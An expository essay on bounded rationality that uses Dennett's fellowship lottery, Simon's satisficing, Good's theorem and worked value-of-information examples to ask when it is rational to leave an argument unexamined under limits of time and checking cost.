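# When it is rational to ignore an argument: limited time, deadlines and the cost of checking claims

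## Why no one can examine every argument

People and institutions meet more arguments than they can examine. A court receives briefs, a journal receives manuscripts, and a voter hears claims about taxes and vaccines, and each has to act after checking at most a small part of them. Whether and when leaving an argument unexamined is rational is a question for epistemology (the study of knowledge and justified belief) and decision theory (the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain).

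The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the problem in *The Moral First Aid Manual* (1986) with an imaginary philosophy department that has agreed to award a twelve-year fellowship to the most promising graduate student in the country. By the deadline it has received 250,000 valid entries, each with a long dossier, writing samples and testimonials. The department has promised to pick the best candidate, every candidate has a right to equal consideration, and it is too late to tighten the entry rules. Reading the files at an hour each would occupy about 125 people full time for a year. The effort would stop the department from teaching, and the cost of hiring qualified readers would bankrupt the award fund, so no one would benefit.

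Dennett put this puzzle to colleagues, and after some exploring they tended to settle on a version of the same plan. The department picks a few criteria that are easy to check and have at least some connection with merit, such as grade point average, number of philosophy courses, or even the weight of the dossier, rejecting the very light and the very heavy. It uses these to eliminate some applicants, then holds a lottery among the rest to choose 50 or 100 finalists. A committee reads the finalists' files carefully and votes.

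This plan will almost certainly miss the best candidate. Suppose, to be pessimistic, that the first cut does no better than chance. The best candidate then has a 1 in 2,500 chance (100/250,000) of reaching the final hundred. But there is about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that the hundred include at least one person from the top 1 per cent of the field, and an over 99 per cent chance that they include someone from the top 5 per cent. The department therefore has a good chance of finding someone very good with 100 hours of reading instead of 250,000.

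The first cut may also be less crude than it looks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes found in 1979 that simple scoring formulas with untuned weights predicted outcomes better than clinicians' intuitive judgment. This is a reason not to assume that careful human reading is always the best method, though it doesn't justify weighing dossiers.

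Dennett thinks that all decisions made under time pressure share the features of this one. All the information is in the files, but the department can't consider it all in time. It relies on rules for eliminating candidates that it knows to be second-rate, because the rules that are easy to use are not the most reliable ones. If no one could think of a rule they trusted at all, he adds, the department would do better to go straight to the lottery. The lottery leaves part of the decision to chance while the department stays responsible for the result, which he calls the scary part. The committee's reading then repairs some of the damage. The decision can still be second-guessed endlessly afterwards. Several losers could probably convince a jury that they were better than the winner, and the department might lose the lawsuit even though it could not have made a better decision at the time.

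Arguments go unexamined in the same way at the meeting where the department makes its plan. Members have more suggestions than they can discuss in two hours. The chairman declines to call on some people who may well have good ideas, picks out a few points that strike him as important, and takes a vote. Dennett finds the same pattern in the thinking of a single member who is deciding whether to insist on being heard. She sets aside some of her own reasons because otherwise she could not listen to anyone else.

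Research funders now do something similar with real grants. In 2022 the British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, began to award its small research grants partly by lot. According to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), its Fellows first check each application against a quality threshold, which about 60 per cent pass, and a lottery then chooses among those. Applications rose from around 600 to over 1,100 in the most recent round, and the Academy has extended the trial to 2028. Assessors no longer have to rank the good applications, but they still have to read every one. A funder with 250,000 applications could not read them all. UKRI, a larger public funder, is testing a measure closer to Dennett's first cut from October 2026, an initial triage in which its own staff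 may reject applications.

### Good enough instead of best

Dennett traces the pattern to Herbert Simon, who used the name satisficing for searching until an option is good enough and then stopping. Simon was criticizing the "economic man" of the textbooks, who knows all his alternatives, can work out what follows from each, and ranks every outcome on one consistent scale. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon found no evidence that people do or can perform these computations in any complex choice. He wanted a standard of rational choice suited to the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. Two years later he named the idea bounded rationality, which means rationality for agents with limited time, memory and computing power.

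One of his examples is the sale of a house. The seller decides that $15,000 is acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, she must answer each before she sees the next, and she takes the first that reaches her price. It may seem irrational to stop at $16,000 when someone might have paid $25,000, but she never has both offers in front of her. Simon also worked out what the ideal seller would do. On any given day her acceptance price should equal the price she can expect to get if she does not sell that day:

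acceptance price today = expected sale price if the house stays unsold today

The rule is short, but applying it requires nearly complete knowledge of how likely each offer is on every later day. Simon's ordinary seller doesn't have that knowledge, so she starts with a high price and adjusts it in response to the offers she gets, without calculating any probabilities.

In chess, eight moves by each player from a middle-game position allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. Simon looked for a clearly winning line instead of the best line, so he had to examine fewer than 100 sequences in each of the two positions he tried.

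Some economists later incorporated this into the older theory. In George Stigler's 1961 account of search, a used-car buyer keeps looking until the cost of one more look equals its expected return. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, replied that this requires the searcher to estimate costs and returns in a situation that was already too complicated for her. A satisficer needs only an aspiration level, a standard for what is good enough, which rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce.

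In his Nobel lecture, Simon said that people facing a problem that is too large can either find the best solution to a simplified version or find a satisfactory solution to a more realistic one. He thought neither approach was better in general. Dennett's committee takes the first approach, cutting the field to a hundred, reading all the finalists and voting for the best of them, whereas the house seller satisfices.

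### What runs out

"There was no time" covers several different shortages, and they do not all excuse the same things.

Time in the narrow sense means hours of attention, and hours spent on one argument can't go to anything else, such as the department's teaching. Simon later wrote that a wealth of information creates "a poverty of attention", a line Jonaityte and Warglien quote in *Attention and Organizations*.

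People can pay others to check some claims for them, but checking can cost more than it is worth. The statistician Leonard Savage gave an example, reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The standard theory of probability requires her to act on everything that follows logically from what she knows, so she ought to compute the digit even if the computing costs more than the prize. Savage thought this was wasteful. He also suspected that any attempt to include the cost of thinking in the theory would lead to paradox, though he could not prove it.

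A reader who lacks the skill to follow a proof may still be unable to follow it after ten more hours. In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, the philosopher David Thorstad separates limits on ability from demands on time and effort by comparing thought with physical action. No one can be obliged to lift a five-ton boulder by hand, because it is impossible. Walking from Oxford to London is possible, but it may be irrational when there is a train. Similarly, one reader may be unable to assess an argument in an unfamiliar technical field, while another could assess it, but only with more work than may be worthwhile.

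Checking an argument can also delay the decision that depends on it. Dennett mentions a weather forecast for the next twenty-four hours that takes thirty-six hours to compute. More staff or a bigger budget might speed it up, but even a perfect forecast is useless to someone deciding whether to sail if it arrives too late. Vetting cost is a useful name for the time, money and delay needed to find out whether a claim or argument is sound. Lack of skill raises that cost, sometimes beyond what the person could manage.

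### Four responses and three questions

Someone who meets an argument can accept it as support for its conclusion, reject it as a failed argument, examine it, or set it aside, leaving it unexamined without judging it false. Examining it takes time and normally ends in acceptance or rejection.

Setting an argument aside looks the same from outside as rejecting it, since either way the argument has no effect on what happens next. In the fellowship example, the committee has judged a finalist when it reads her file and votes her down. It has not judged a candidate who loses in the lottery, and a letter telling him that the department had carefully considered his application and found it wanting would be a lie. The candidate with the overweight dossier falls in between, because the department has judged him, but by a proxy in which it has little faith. It should be ready to revise that judgment.

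Much confusion about ignoring arguments comes from failing to separate the questions of what to examine, what to believe and what to do. Thorstad recommends assessing the process of inquiry separately from the beliefs it produces. "Don't look into that conspiracy theory, it's a waste of time" is advice about how to spend one's time, and it may be good advice even if the theory is true. In a Syndicate symposium on Thorstad's book *Inquiry Under Bounds*, the philosopher Alexandra Peláez objects that practical considerations cannot be all that matters in inquiry. She argues that a person who unwisely decides to investigate the theory can still investigate it well or badly, depending on how she weighs counter-evidence and picks her sources. Thorstad answers that inquiry may have internal standards of this kind, but that their existence does not yet settle how anyone ought to inquire. They agree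 that whether to start investigating is a practical matter.

The length of a file can be a reason not to read it, but it is not evidence about the applicant's merit. The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford took the severe view that a man too busy to examine a question should be too busy to hold a belief about it. Deciding what to do is also different from deciding what to believe. When the department announces its winner, its members should think it very unlikely that she was the best of the 250,000 applicants, but they should still give her the fellowship.

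### Degrees of belief

Belief in these discussions is usually a matter of degree, called a credence, which runs from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence bears on a hypothesis. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a committee member thinks that 20 of the 100 finalists are outstanding. Before she opens a file, her credence that the candidate is outstanding is 0.2. The file contains a letter calling the candidate the best student in a decade. From experience, she estimates that 60 per cent of outstanding candidates have such a letter, as do 20 per cent of the rest, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. She would therefore expect 12 outstanding finalists (60 per cent of 20) and 16 others (20 per cent of 80) to have one. Her credence should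 rise to 12/28, or about 0.43.

If she then learns that this referee writes the same sentence about everyone, the ratio for his letter is 1 and her credence goes back to 0.2. The letter is unchanged, but she has revised her estimate of how often such words turn up when the claim is false. Finding out how often they do may take a telephone call she has no time to make. Arguments raise the same difficulty, because how far a persuasive one should move someone depends on how often she would meet an equally persuasive one for a false conclusion.

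### A policy or an excuse

Philosophers disagree about whether it is irrational to leave something out of account when a person lacks the time or ability to consider it. On one view, the ideal thinker takes everything into account and the rest of us fall short; shortage of time explains the failure and perhaps excuses it. Ralph Wedgwood pictures the ideal as an angel perched in the thinker's head who carries out every calculation she needs. Thorstad leans towards the opposite view, that there is only one kind of rationality and that it already allows for cognitive limits. Nobody thinks a person even slightly irrational for failing to lift a boulder that is too heavy for her, and on this view thinking should be treated the same way. This seems right about what to examine, but it is less obviously right about belief, because a method that takes little effort can leave a person with a false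 opinion that she holds too firmly.

A more practical worry is that people can nearly always plead limited time. Dennett notes how easily people retreat from claiming "this was the best possible procedure" to claiming "this was the best we could come up with, given our limitations", which is much harder to refute. He adds that people in effect hear a thousand cries for help every day, each with information about how to respond. They cope by relying on defaults, supported by what he calls conversation-stoppers, that shield their attention from almost everything except their current projects. Everyone needs such defaults, but they also suit people who would rather ignore a particular cry for help.

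One test is how much is at stake. In a post on The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds*, Thorstad says a theory of rational inquiry should favour quick thinking about small matters and slow thinking about large ones. He would defend someone who assumes that a tree in his home town is a pine, but not someone who assumes that a woman in a boardroom is a secretary. Both save effort with the same kind of shortcut, and he distinguishes them by how much harm they risk.

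Stakes do not settle every case, though. Suppose two chairmen each refuse to hear a colleague because the meeting has ten minutes left. One has held every speaker to the same limit, while the other let his allies run over and brought up the time only when an opponent stood to speak. Both are equally short of time, and they may be refusing to hear the same argument. But the second chairman is practicing motivated dismissal, which is ignoring an argument because its conclusion is unwelcome, whatever the stated reason. Since both chairmen can truthfully say that time is short, something else has to distinguish a rational policy of ignoring arguments from an excuse.

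## When checking a claim is worth its cost

One way to judge the two chairmen is to ask how much the unheard colleague could have helped the meeting. Decision theorists call this the value of information, meaning how much learning something is expected to improve a decision. If it was worth less than the time needed to hear him out, the meeting could not expect to gain by listening, whatever the chairman's motive. But the theory begins with a theorem that seems to favour listening to everyone.

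### Good's theorem

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent never expects to do worse by accepting free information before deciding. Torsell (2024) points out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Frank Ramsey had already reached the result in an unpublished note and that Hosiasson had anticipated Good's argument in a 1931 paper.

Suppose an agent has several options, and each option has a utility (a number for how much she values the outcome) in every possible state of the world. An option's expected utility is the average of its utilities, weighted by her credence in each state. She can choose now, or first learn which of several possible results is true. Good's theorem is that learning first has at least as high an expected utility as choosing now, and a higher one if she gives some credence to a result that would make her original choice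 no longer the best.

The proof is short. Let o* be the option she would choose now. Its expected utility (EU) is the average of what she would expect from it after each result:

EU(o*) = P(E₁) × EU(o* given E₁) + P(E₂) × EU(o* given E₂) + …

If she learns the result first, she could still choose o* every time and get the same total. In fact she will choose whichever option is best given the result, so each term either stays the same or rises:

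EU(learn, then choose) = P(E₁) × (best EU given E₁) + P(E₂) × (best EU given E₂) + … ≥ EU(o*)

Pettigrew (2024) reaches the same conclusion in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, using a principle of Leonard Savage's. Savage imagined a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Democrats would win the next election, and also if he knew the Republicans would. He should buy it without waiting for the result. Similarly, someone who would be glad to have learned the answer to a question, whatever it turned out to be, should want to learn it now.

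True information can still make someone worse off. In Pettigrew's example, a person thinks it equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying indoors is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so she plans to stay in. Then she learns that it isn't raining. Going out now averages 10, so she goes, but it is windy and she gets 6 instead of 8. The theorem only concerns what she can expect before she learns anything. She had a two-thirds chance of learning that it wasn't raining and going out for an expected 10, and a one-third chance of learning that it was raining and staying in for 8. That averages 9⅓, which is 1⅓ more than she would get without the information.

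Good's proof depends on several assumptions:

- The information is free in money, time, attention and anything else the agent cares about.
- Getting it does not change how the options would turn out.
- She maximizes expected utility and has one precise credence for each state.
- She is certain that she will update by conditionalization, which means that her new credence in a hypothesis will be her old credence in it given what she has learned.
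- What she learns is true, and the possible results do not overlap, so that exactly one of them is true in any state.

The last assumption is easier to break than it looks. Pettigrew describes a handkerchief that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner will answer "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. A bet pays 3 points if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. Before asking, the agent should decline the bet, because it loses a third of a point on average. After either answer, if she considers only its literal meaning, she gives teal a probability of one half and takes the bet. Although the answer is true, she would have done better not to ask. If she knew how the owner picks his answers, she could infer that "teal or ochre" means ochre, and asking would be worthwhile. Anyone reading an advocate's memo is in a similar position,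 since the advocate has chosen which true things to mention.

### The official and the memo

Gathering evidence almost always has a cost. Pettigrew subtracts that cost from the utility the evidence brings, then compares the result with the utility of doing anything else. By this reasoning, a person should examine an argument only if the value of the information exceeds the cost of checking it.

Suppose an official must choose between two policies and is 90 per cent confident that A is better than B. The right choice is worth 100 and the wrong one 0. A long memo argues for B. If she ignores it and adopts A, her expected value is 90. She could instead ask an analyst to work through the memo and report which policy is better. Suppose the analyst gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time, whichever policy is better.

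| Check | Credence in B if the analyst reports for B | Expected payoff | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90 | – |
| 80% accurate | 0.31 | 90 | 0 |
| 95% accurate | 0.68 | 95 | 5 |
| Perfect | 1 | 100 | 10 |

The perfect check is worth 10 because it lets her avoid A in the one case in ten where A is the wrong choice. The 95 per cent check is worth only 5 because it sometimes fails to show that B is better and sometimes leads her to reject A when A was right.

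The 80 per cent check is worth nothing because she will adopt A whatever the analyst reports. She starts out thinking A is nine times as likely as B to be better, so a report for B would need a likelihood ratio above 9 to change her mind, and this one would have a ratio of 4 (0.8 divided by 0.2). If she followed the analyst's advice anyway, her expected payoff would fall to 80.

A series of checks can be worth making even when no single one could change the decision. If two analysts who are each 80 per cent accurate work independently and both favour B, the combined likelihood ratio is 16, and she should switch. Having both analysts is worth 2.8.

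The 80 per cent check is worth nothing for this decision, but it would still move her credence in A to 0.97 or down to 0.69. Pettigrew cites Graham Oddie's 1997 theorem that free evidence never makes credences less accurate in expectation. A historian of the policy would therefore have a reason to read the memo, even though the official does not. Pettigrew adds that, from this purely epistemic point of view, there is nearly always something more to find out, and inquiry stops only because further evidence is unavailable or costs too much.

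The weak point of the calculation is the official's credence of 0.9 in A. If she is overconfident and it should have been 0.6, the perfect check is worth 40 and the 80 per cent check is worth 20. An overconfident person will therefore undervalue the checks that could correct her, even if she does the arithmetic correctly. If the right choice were worth 1,000, every check in the table would be worth ten times as much, which gives the memo's author a reason to exaggerate the stakes. The calculation also takes time, so she could ask whether it is worth doing, then whether that question is worth answering, and so on without end.

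### Delay, deadlines and reversible choices

Now suppose that every check takes a month, and a month without either policy means a loss of 7. The perfect check still gives a net gain of 3. The 95 per cent check gives a net loss of 2, so the official should adopt A without reading the memo. With this delay, a check has to be more than 97 per cent accurate to be worth waiting for.

Suppose instead that the official faces a fixed deadline. She loses nothing by waiting until Friday, when the chance to choose lapses and the payoff drops to 0. A perfect check that will finish on Monday is as useless as Dennett's late weather forecast. If the check has some chance r of finishing in time, its value depends on whether she can stop it early. If she can adopt A on Friday afternoon while the analyst is still working, starting the check raises her expected payoff from 90 to 90 + 10r, so a 50 per cent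 chance of finishing adds 5. But if the rules forbid a decision while a review is open, her expected payoff is 100r, and she should start the check only if it is more than 90 per cent likely to finish on time.

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) gives an example with a hard deadline. A person without a computer has to say whether a number is prime. A correct answer scores 10 and "pass" scores 1, but taking more than about a million steps subtracts 10. A late correct answer therefore scores 0, less than passing at once. The person may do better with a quick method that is usually right than with a slow one that is always right.

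Now suppose the official's decision is reversible. She can adopt A today, have the memo checked while A is running, and switch to B later, which would lower her payoff by 30. With the perfect check, she will switch only if B is better, which she thinks has a 1 in 10 chance. Her expected payoff is 100 − 0.1 × 30 = 97, compared with 93 if she waits for the check and 90 if she never checks. Acting first is better than waiting because she avoids a certain loss of 7 and will probably never lose the 30. This holds as long as the loss from switching is less than 70.

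The 95 per cent check was not worth waiting for, but it is just worth having if the decision-maker can start with A and switch to B later at a cost of 30. The analyst will report for B 14 per cent of the time, so the expected payoff with the check is 95 − 0.14 × 30 = 90.8, compared with 90 without it. If switching cost 40, the decision-maker would stay with A even after a report for B, and the check would again be worth nothing.

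If A means demolishing a building, she can't undo it, so she has to check beforehand or not at all. Even then, she should demolish without reading the memo if the month's delay would cost 12, which is more than even a perfect check is worth. When a choice is reversible, "we can always change it later" is only a reason to put off reading the memo, so an official who says this should be able to say when she will read it.

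### When to stop reading

An official who reads the memo herself also has to decide how much of it to read. In a simple model of this decision by Halpern and colleagues, a fact is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The reader has a set of independent signals about it, each correct with the same probability, which is above one half. Each signal she reads lowers her payoff by c. After reading m signals, she guesses the fact's value and receives 1 − mc if she is right and −mc if she is wrong.

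Suppose each signal is correct 70 per cent of the time and the reader goes with the majority. The table shows her expected payoff, minus the cost of reading, for three values of c.

| Signals read | Chance of a correct guess | Payoff if c = 0.02 | Payoff if c = 0.03 | Payoff if c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.680 | 0.670 | **0.650** |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.724 | **0.694** | 0.634 |
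| 5 | 0.837 | **0.737** | 0.687 | 0.587 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.734 | 0.664 | 0.524 |

The first signal adds 20 percentage points to her chance of being right. The next two together add 8.4 points, and the two after that add 5.3. She should stop at five signals if each costs 0.02, at three if each costs 0.03, and at one if each costs 0.05. Halpern and colleagues show that for any cost above zero, she should ignore every further signal after some point.

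The table leaves out even numbers because a second signal doesn't help without a third. It either agrees with the first or produces a tie, so her chance of being right stays at 0.70. A reader who asked only whether the next signal was worth its cost would always stop after one, which is too early at the two lower costs.

She can do better by deciding after each signal whether to read another. If c is 0.03, her best policy is to read until one answer is ahead by two. On average, this takes about 3.4 signals and earns 0.741, compared with 0.694 for always reading three. But the order of the signals now matters a lot. If the first two both point to 1, her credence in 1 is about 0.845 and she stops, so she won't see the next twenty, which might all point to 0.

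Psychologists have found that people give too much weight to what they hear first, and that many seem to ignore all further information once they are confident enough. Halpern and colleagues argue that even a perfectly rational reader would show this bias if taking in information required a little time or effort.

They explain belief polarization, in which people move further apart after seeing the same evidence, in a similar way. Suppose two readers correctly judge everything they read, and each stops reading once her credence in either guilt or innocence reaches about 0.845. One starts with a credence of 0.7 that a defendant is guilty and the other starts at 0.3. The first item in the file points to guilt and the rest point to innocence, each as strongly as the signals above. The first item raises the first reader's credence from 0.7 to 0.845, so she stops, convinced of guilt. It raises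 the second reader's credence from 0.3 to 0.5, so she reads on, and she stops two items later with a credence in guilt of about 0.155.

*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) applies the same idea to people's tendency to stick with what they have. When Harvard offered its professors new health plans, those already enrolled in a plan chose the new ones much less often than newly hired colleagues did. Someone who is fairly content with her plan can reasonably decide that comparing the alternatives isn't worth the effort, while a newcomer has to compare them anyway.

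In these models, a more confident reader has less to gain from checking a claim. Vaccari (2024), in *Belief patterns with information processing*, calculates how much less. Two people bet on whether A or B is true, for a prize of 1. The first starts with a credence of 0.7 in A and the second with 0.3. Both see a free signal that is right 60 per cent of the time. It favours A, so their credences rise to 0.78 and 0.39. A closer reading would reveal a second signal that is right 80 per cent of the time. That signal is worth about 0.02 to the first person, who is already 78 per cent confident in A, and about 0.19 to the second, who still leans towards B with 61 per cent confidence. If the closer reading costs 0.10, only the second person will do it.

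If the free signal had favoured B, their roles would have been reversed. Each is willing to look more closely only when the first impression goes against her view. Examining evidence against one's view harder than evidence for it is known as differential scrutiny. Here it comes entirely from saving effort, though it looks like prejudice from outside.

These results show that the cost of checking could produce the patterns, but not that it explains them in real people, who may also stop reading because they dislike the conclusion the file seems to support. In the model, the reader is entitled to a credence of 0.845 when she stops, and no higher, because the unread signals give her no reason to raise it.

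### What a reader learns from an argument

The memo may contain no new facts and instead show that things the official already knows favour B. The discussion so far has treated it as new information, like a thermometer reading.

Standard probability theory cannot represent this kind of learning. Under the theory, an ideal Bayesian (someone whose credences obey the theory and who updates by conditionalization) already knows everything that follows from her evidence, as in Savage's example of the digit of π. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience. A valid argument from premises she already accepts therefore has no value to her, and only a bounded agent can learn from one.

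Good took up the problem in later work on what he called dynamic or evolving probabilities, which change through thought alone. A chess player may give a move an even chance of winning, analyse it for ten minutes, and become nearly certain that it wins, though the board has not changed.

Ian Hacking proposed a more general solution in 1967, which Pettigrew has developed. Hacking allows a person to take seriously possibilities that are logically impossible. Reasoning then works like gathering evidence, because both rule out possibilities. Pettigrew's example is Jonas, a beginner in logic who has to say whether "if p, then if q then p" is true in every case. Its truth table has four rows, and for all Jonas knows each could come out true or false, which makes 16 possible columns. Only one of them has "true" in every row, so he starts with a credence of 1/16. As he completes the rows, his credence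 rises to 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and then 1. Completing each row takes effort and has an expected benefit, so the rule for deciding whether to gather information also applies to thinking.

According to Hacking, this does not excuse a person who claims to be unsure whether it is either raining or not raining. Working that out takes almost no effort and is useful all the time, so it is irrational not to have done it. Jonas had no such reason to investigate his formula before his teacher asked.

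Pettigrew applies the same reasoning to a case from Jane Friedman. A glazier is counting the windows of the Chrysler Building for a lucrative bid when she overhears that Madison Avenue runs north-east to south-west. She already knows that Park Avenue is parallel to it, so she could work out which way Park Avenue runs, but she would lose count. She should keep counting. If she had overheard a stranger describing a numb face and blurred vision, she should stop counting and think about what the symptoms mean. In both cases she has evidence whose consequences she has not worked out, but working them out is worth more in the second.

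Halpern and Pass show that the standard way of valuing information can go badly wrong when it ignores the effort of thinking. In their example, a safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000 that is worth $1 million to whoever learns it. The combination is a string of 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits of the combination tells a person nothing about the secret number, so the standard value of that information is zero. Yet it cuts the combinations she has to try from about a trillion to about a million, and she would gladly pay for it. An argument can also help by making a problem small enough to solve.

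A bounded agent can follow the theory only so closely. In *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, Liu (2026) considers someone who knows how a signal is produced, as an investor may know how a firm prepares its accounts, but has to work out the likelihoods herself. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, Liu proves that no fast method finds the best choice in every case, even with only two possible signals. The exception is when one option is best whatever the facts are, so the signal can be ignored. This is a worst-case result, and Liu also shows that simulating the process many times gives good choices with high probability when the number of possible signals is limited. For the official, the result suggests that a figure such as "95 per cent accurate" will usually have to come from the analyst's record on similar memos.

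A deadline can also interrupt reasoning. Pettigrew thinks the person should then act on the credences she has reached, provided that each step was worth taking. Julia Staffel agrees when the deadline interrupts evidence-gathering, but she thinks acting on half-finished reasoning is a worse failing. Pettigrew replies that we should criticize the person only if she had time to finish. He seems right about blame, but an official who has read the case for B and not yet the objections should remember that the author chose that order.

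### Refusing free information

Some people would rather not have information even if getting it takes no time, effort or money. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld collected such cases in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), including some where a person assigns an event a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which Pettigrew discusses, shows how this can happen. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. One bet pays £1 million on red or yellow, and another pays the same on black or yellow. People tend to prefer the black-or-yellow bet, because its chance of winning is two-thirds, while the other's could be as low as one-third. Suppose someone always chooses the bet with the better worst case, and a friend offers to tell her whether the ball drawn is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, she will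 switch to the red-or-yellow bet, because there may be no black balls. Accepting the offer therefore amounts to swapping the bet she prefers for the other one, so she would pay her friend to keep quiet. *Can free evidence be bad?* generalizes the point by showing that Good's theorem fails under the plausible existing decision theories for imprecise beliefs.

Aversion to risk can have the same effect. In a version of Maurice Allais's lottery, a person holds one of 100 numbered tickets and chooses between £1 million if her number is 90 or above and £5 million if it is 91 or above. She may well prefer the £5 million option. But if she first learned that her number was 90 or above, she would be choosing between a certain £1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of £5 million, and she might take the certain million. If so, she has a reason not to find out before choosing. Lara Buchak defends a theory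 of choice that permits such preferences, and she argues in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) that the risk of misleading evidence can outweigh the possible gains from looking for more. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that if Buchak's kind of risk-avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can even be epistemically commendable.

In both examples, the person expects that after learning the information she will choose differently from how she now wants to choose. If she could bind herself to her present choice, the information would not harm her. The philosopher Wheeler holds that every supposed exception to Good's principle involves a hidden cost of learning, and that once this cost is made explicit the problem is an ordinary trade-off. Whether or not Wheeler is right, these cases are of little use to the official with the memo, who maximizes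 expected utility and has a precise credence.

A different exception could easily apply to her. Neth (2023), in *Rational Aversion to Information*, drops the assumption that the agent is certain she will update by conditionalization, and shows that rationality can then require her to reject free, relevant information. Suppose the memo is sure to convince the official if B is better, but also has a 20 per cent chance of convincing her if A is better. If it convinces her, she should raise her credence that B is better from 0.1 to about 0.36 and still adopt A. But if she knows that she would adopt B instead, reading the memo has an expected payoff of 82, compared with 90 for not reading it. She should then read it only if its chance of convincing her when A is better is below about 11 per cent.

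## Rules that end deliberation and leave some reasons out

The official also needs time to work out whether the memo is worth reading, and time to decide whether to work that out. Philosophers call this the regress problem. It is one of the main reasons for thinking that people with limited time need rules as well as calculations.

### The regress

The argument has four premises:

- A rational person chooses the best of the things she can do.
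- Thinking takes time and effort, so she has to choose how much to think and by what method.
- To choose a method well, she has to think about which method is best.
- Thinking about methods also takes time and effort, so she has to choose how much of that to do, and so on.

The argument seems to imply that she must complete an endless series of choices before she can rationally do anything. But people do sometimes act rationally, so something in the argument must be wrong.

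Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, uses the example of saving for retirement. The first-level question is how many dollars to save this year. The second is how to work that out, and the third is how to choose a way of working it out. Each level adds something that the level below left out, so there is no obvious place to stop. Some economists have tried to deal with all the levels at once by looking for the limit that they approach. But the limit problem may have no acceptable solution, and then nothing would be rational. Philippe Mongin found in 2000 that a solution exists only if the person's way of deliberating leads her to the same act whatever the facts are, which would usually be a bad way to deliberate.

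An endless series of questions can take a finite amount of time. If reading the memo took a day, deciding whether to read it half a day, deciding whether to decide a quarter of a day, and so on, the official could finish everything in two days. But the higher questions get harder. Thorstad says the effort of solving them rises rapidly from level to level, while the benefit soon dwindles.

Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* uses a story about three robots to show how deliberation can go wrong. Each robot has to rescue its spare battery from a room where the battery and a time bomb sit on the same wagon. The first robot pulls the wagon out without realizing that the bomb will come too. Its designers then build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans, and the bomb explodes just after it proves that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They build a third that identifies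 the irrelevant consequences of its plan and ignores them. It sits outside the room, and when the designers shout at it to do something, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of consequences. It is still adding each one it finds irrelevant to a list when the bomb goes off.

The third robot has to examine each consequence before it can ignore it. A reader who had to examine every argument before ignoring it would have the same problem. She needs to skip most arguments without considering what they say, so she has to rely on things she can notice at a glance, such as the subject, length or author.

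People evidently manage something like this. Someone making a midnight sandwich knows that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives, but never has to consider it. Dennett doesn't claim to know how we do it. He thinks that research on artificial intelligence uncovered the problem, but that it applies to all intelligent beings. Earlier philosophers missed it, he thinks, because they took for granted that the right thoughts would come to mind.

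### Where to stop

One reply to the regress is that a person can't wait until she has settled all these questions. At every moment she is either acting or thinking further, and continuing to think is itself a choice. She can only ask which of the two looks better now and do that, so she never has to finish the series before acting. But this leaves open what would make her view sensible, and an impatient person will always think acting now looks better.

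Another reply is to lower the standard. Jon Elster argued that at some level a person should stop deliberating and act, settling for what is good enough. The philosopher Michael Slote went further and made "good enough" the standard of right action. In his example, a woman sells her house for a satisfactory price although she could get more with no added delay or uncertainty. Unlike Simon's house seller, who accepts an offer because she doesn't know what the next one will be, Slote's seller is turning down free money. Thorstad can't see how that could be rational, since the seller could at least give the money to charity.

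He also doubts that satisficing would stop the regress. Someone who acts without further thought has no guarantee that the result will be good enough. And to satisfice, she has to decide how high to set her standard, when to lower it and in what order to look at the options, and she could deliberate about each of these.

Simon preferred to judge the deliberation. He called behaviour procedurally rational "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation". On this view, if it is rational for a traveller to follow the rule of booking the first hotel room that meets her requirements, then it is also rational to book the room the rule leads her to. Some theorists apply the idea to the whole tower, looking for the best option at any level and counting whatever follows from it as rational.

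Thorstad objects that this makes it impossible to approve of how someone managed her thinking while criticizing what she thought. Suppose that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, though it costs 5. They have used a shortcut that fails here. They may still be supervising their thinking well, because catching every bad shortcut would mean checking every shortcut, and that would take more effort than avoiding the occasional mistake is worth. But the answer is still wrong, and people take it back when they see why. If good supervision made the answer rational, they would be entitled to stick to it.

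Thorstad's own solution is to judge the booking and the method of choosing it separately. A booking is rational if no other booking has a higher expected utility, and a method is rational if no other method does, counting the effort it takes. Suppose a traveller wants a three-star room with breakfast for under $150, within five miles of her conference. Her search excludes an excellent $100 room six miles away, and she books a barely acceptable one at the top of her price range. Thorstad would say that she decided in a rational way but made an irrational booking.

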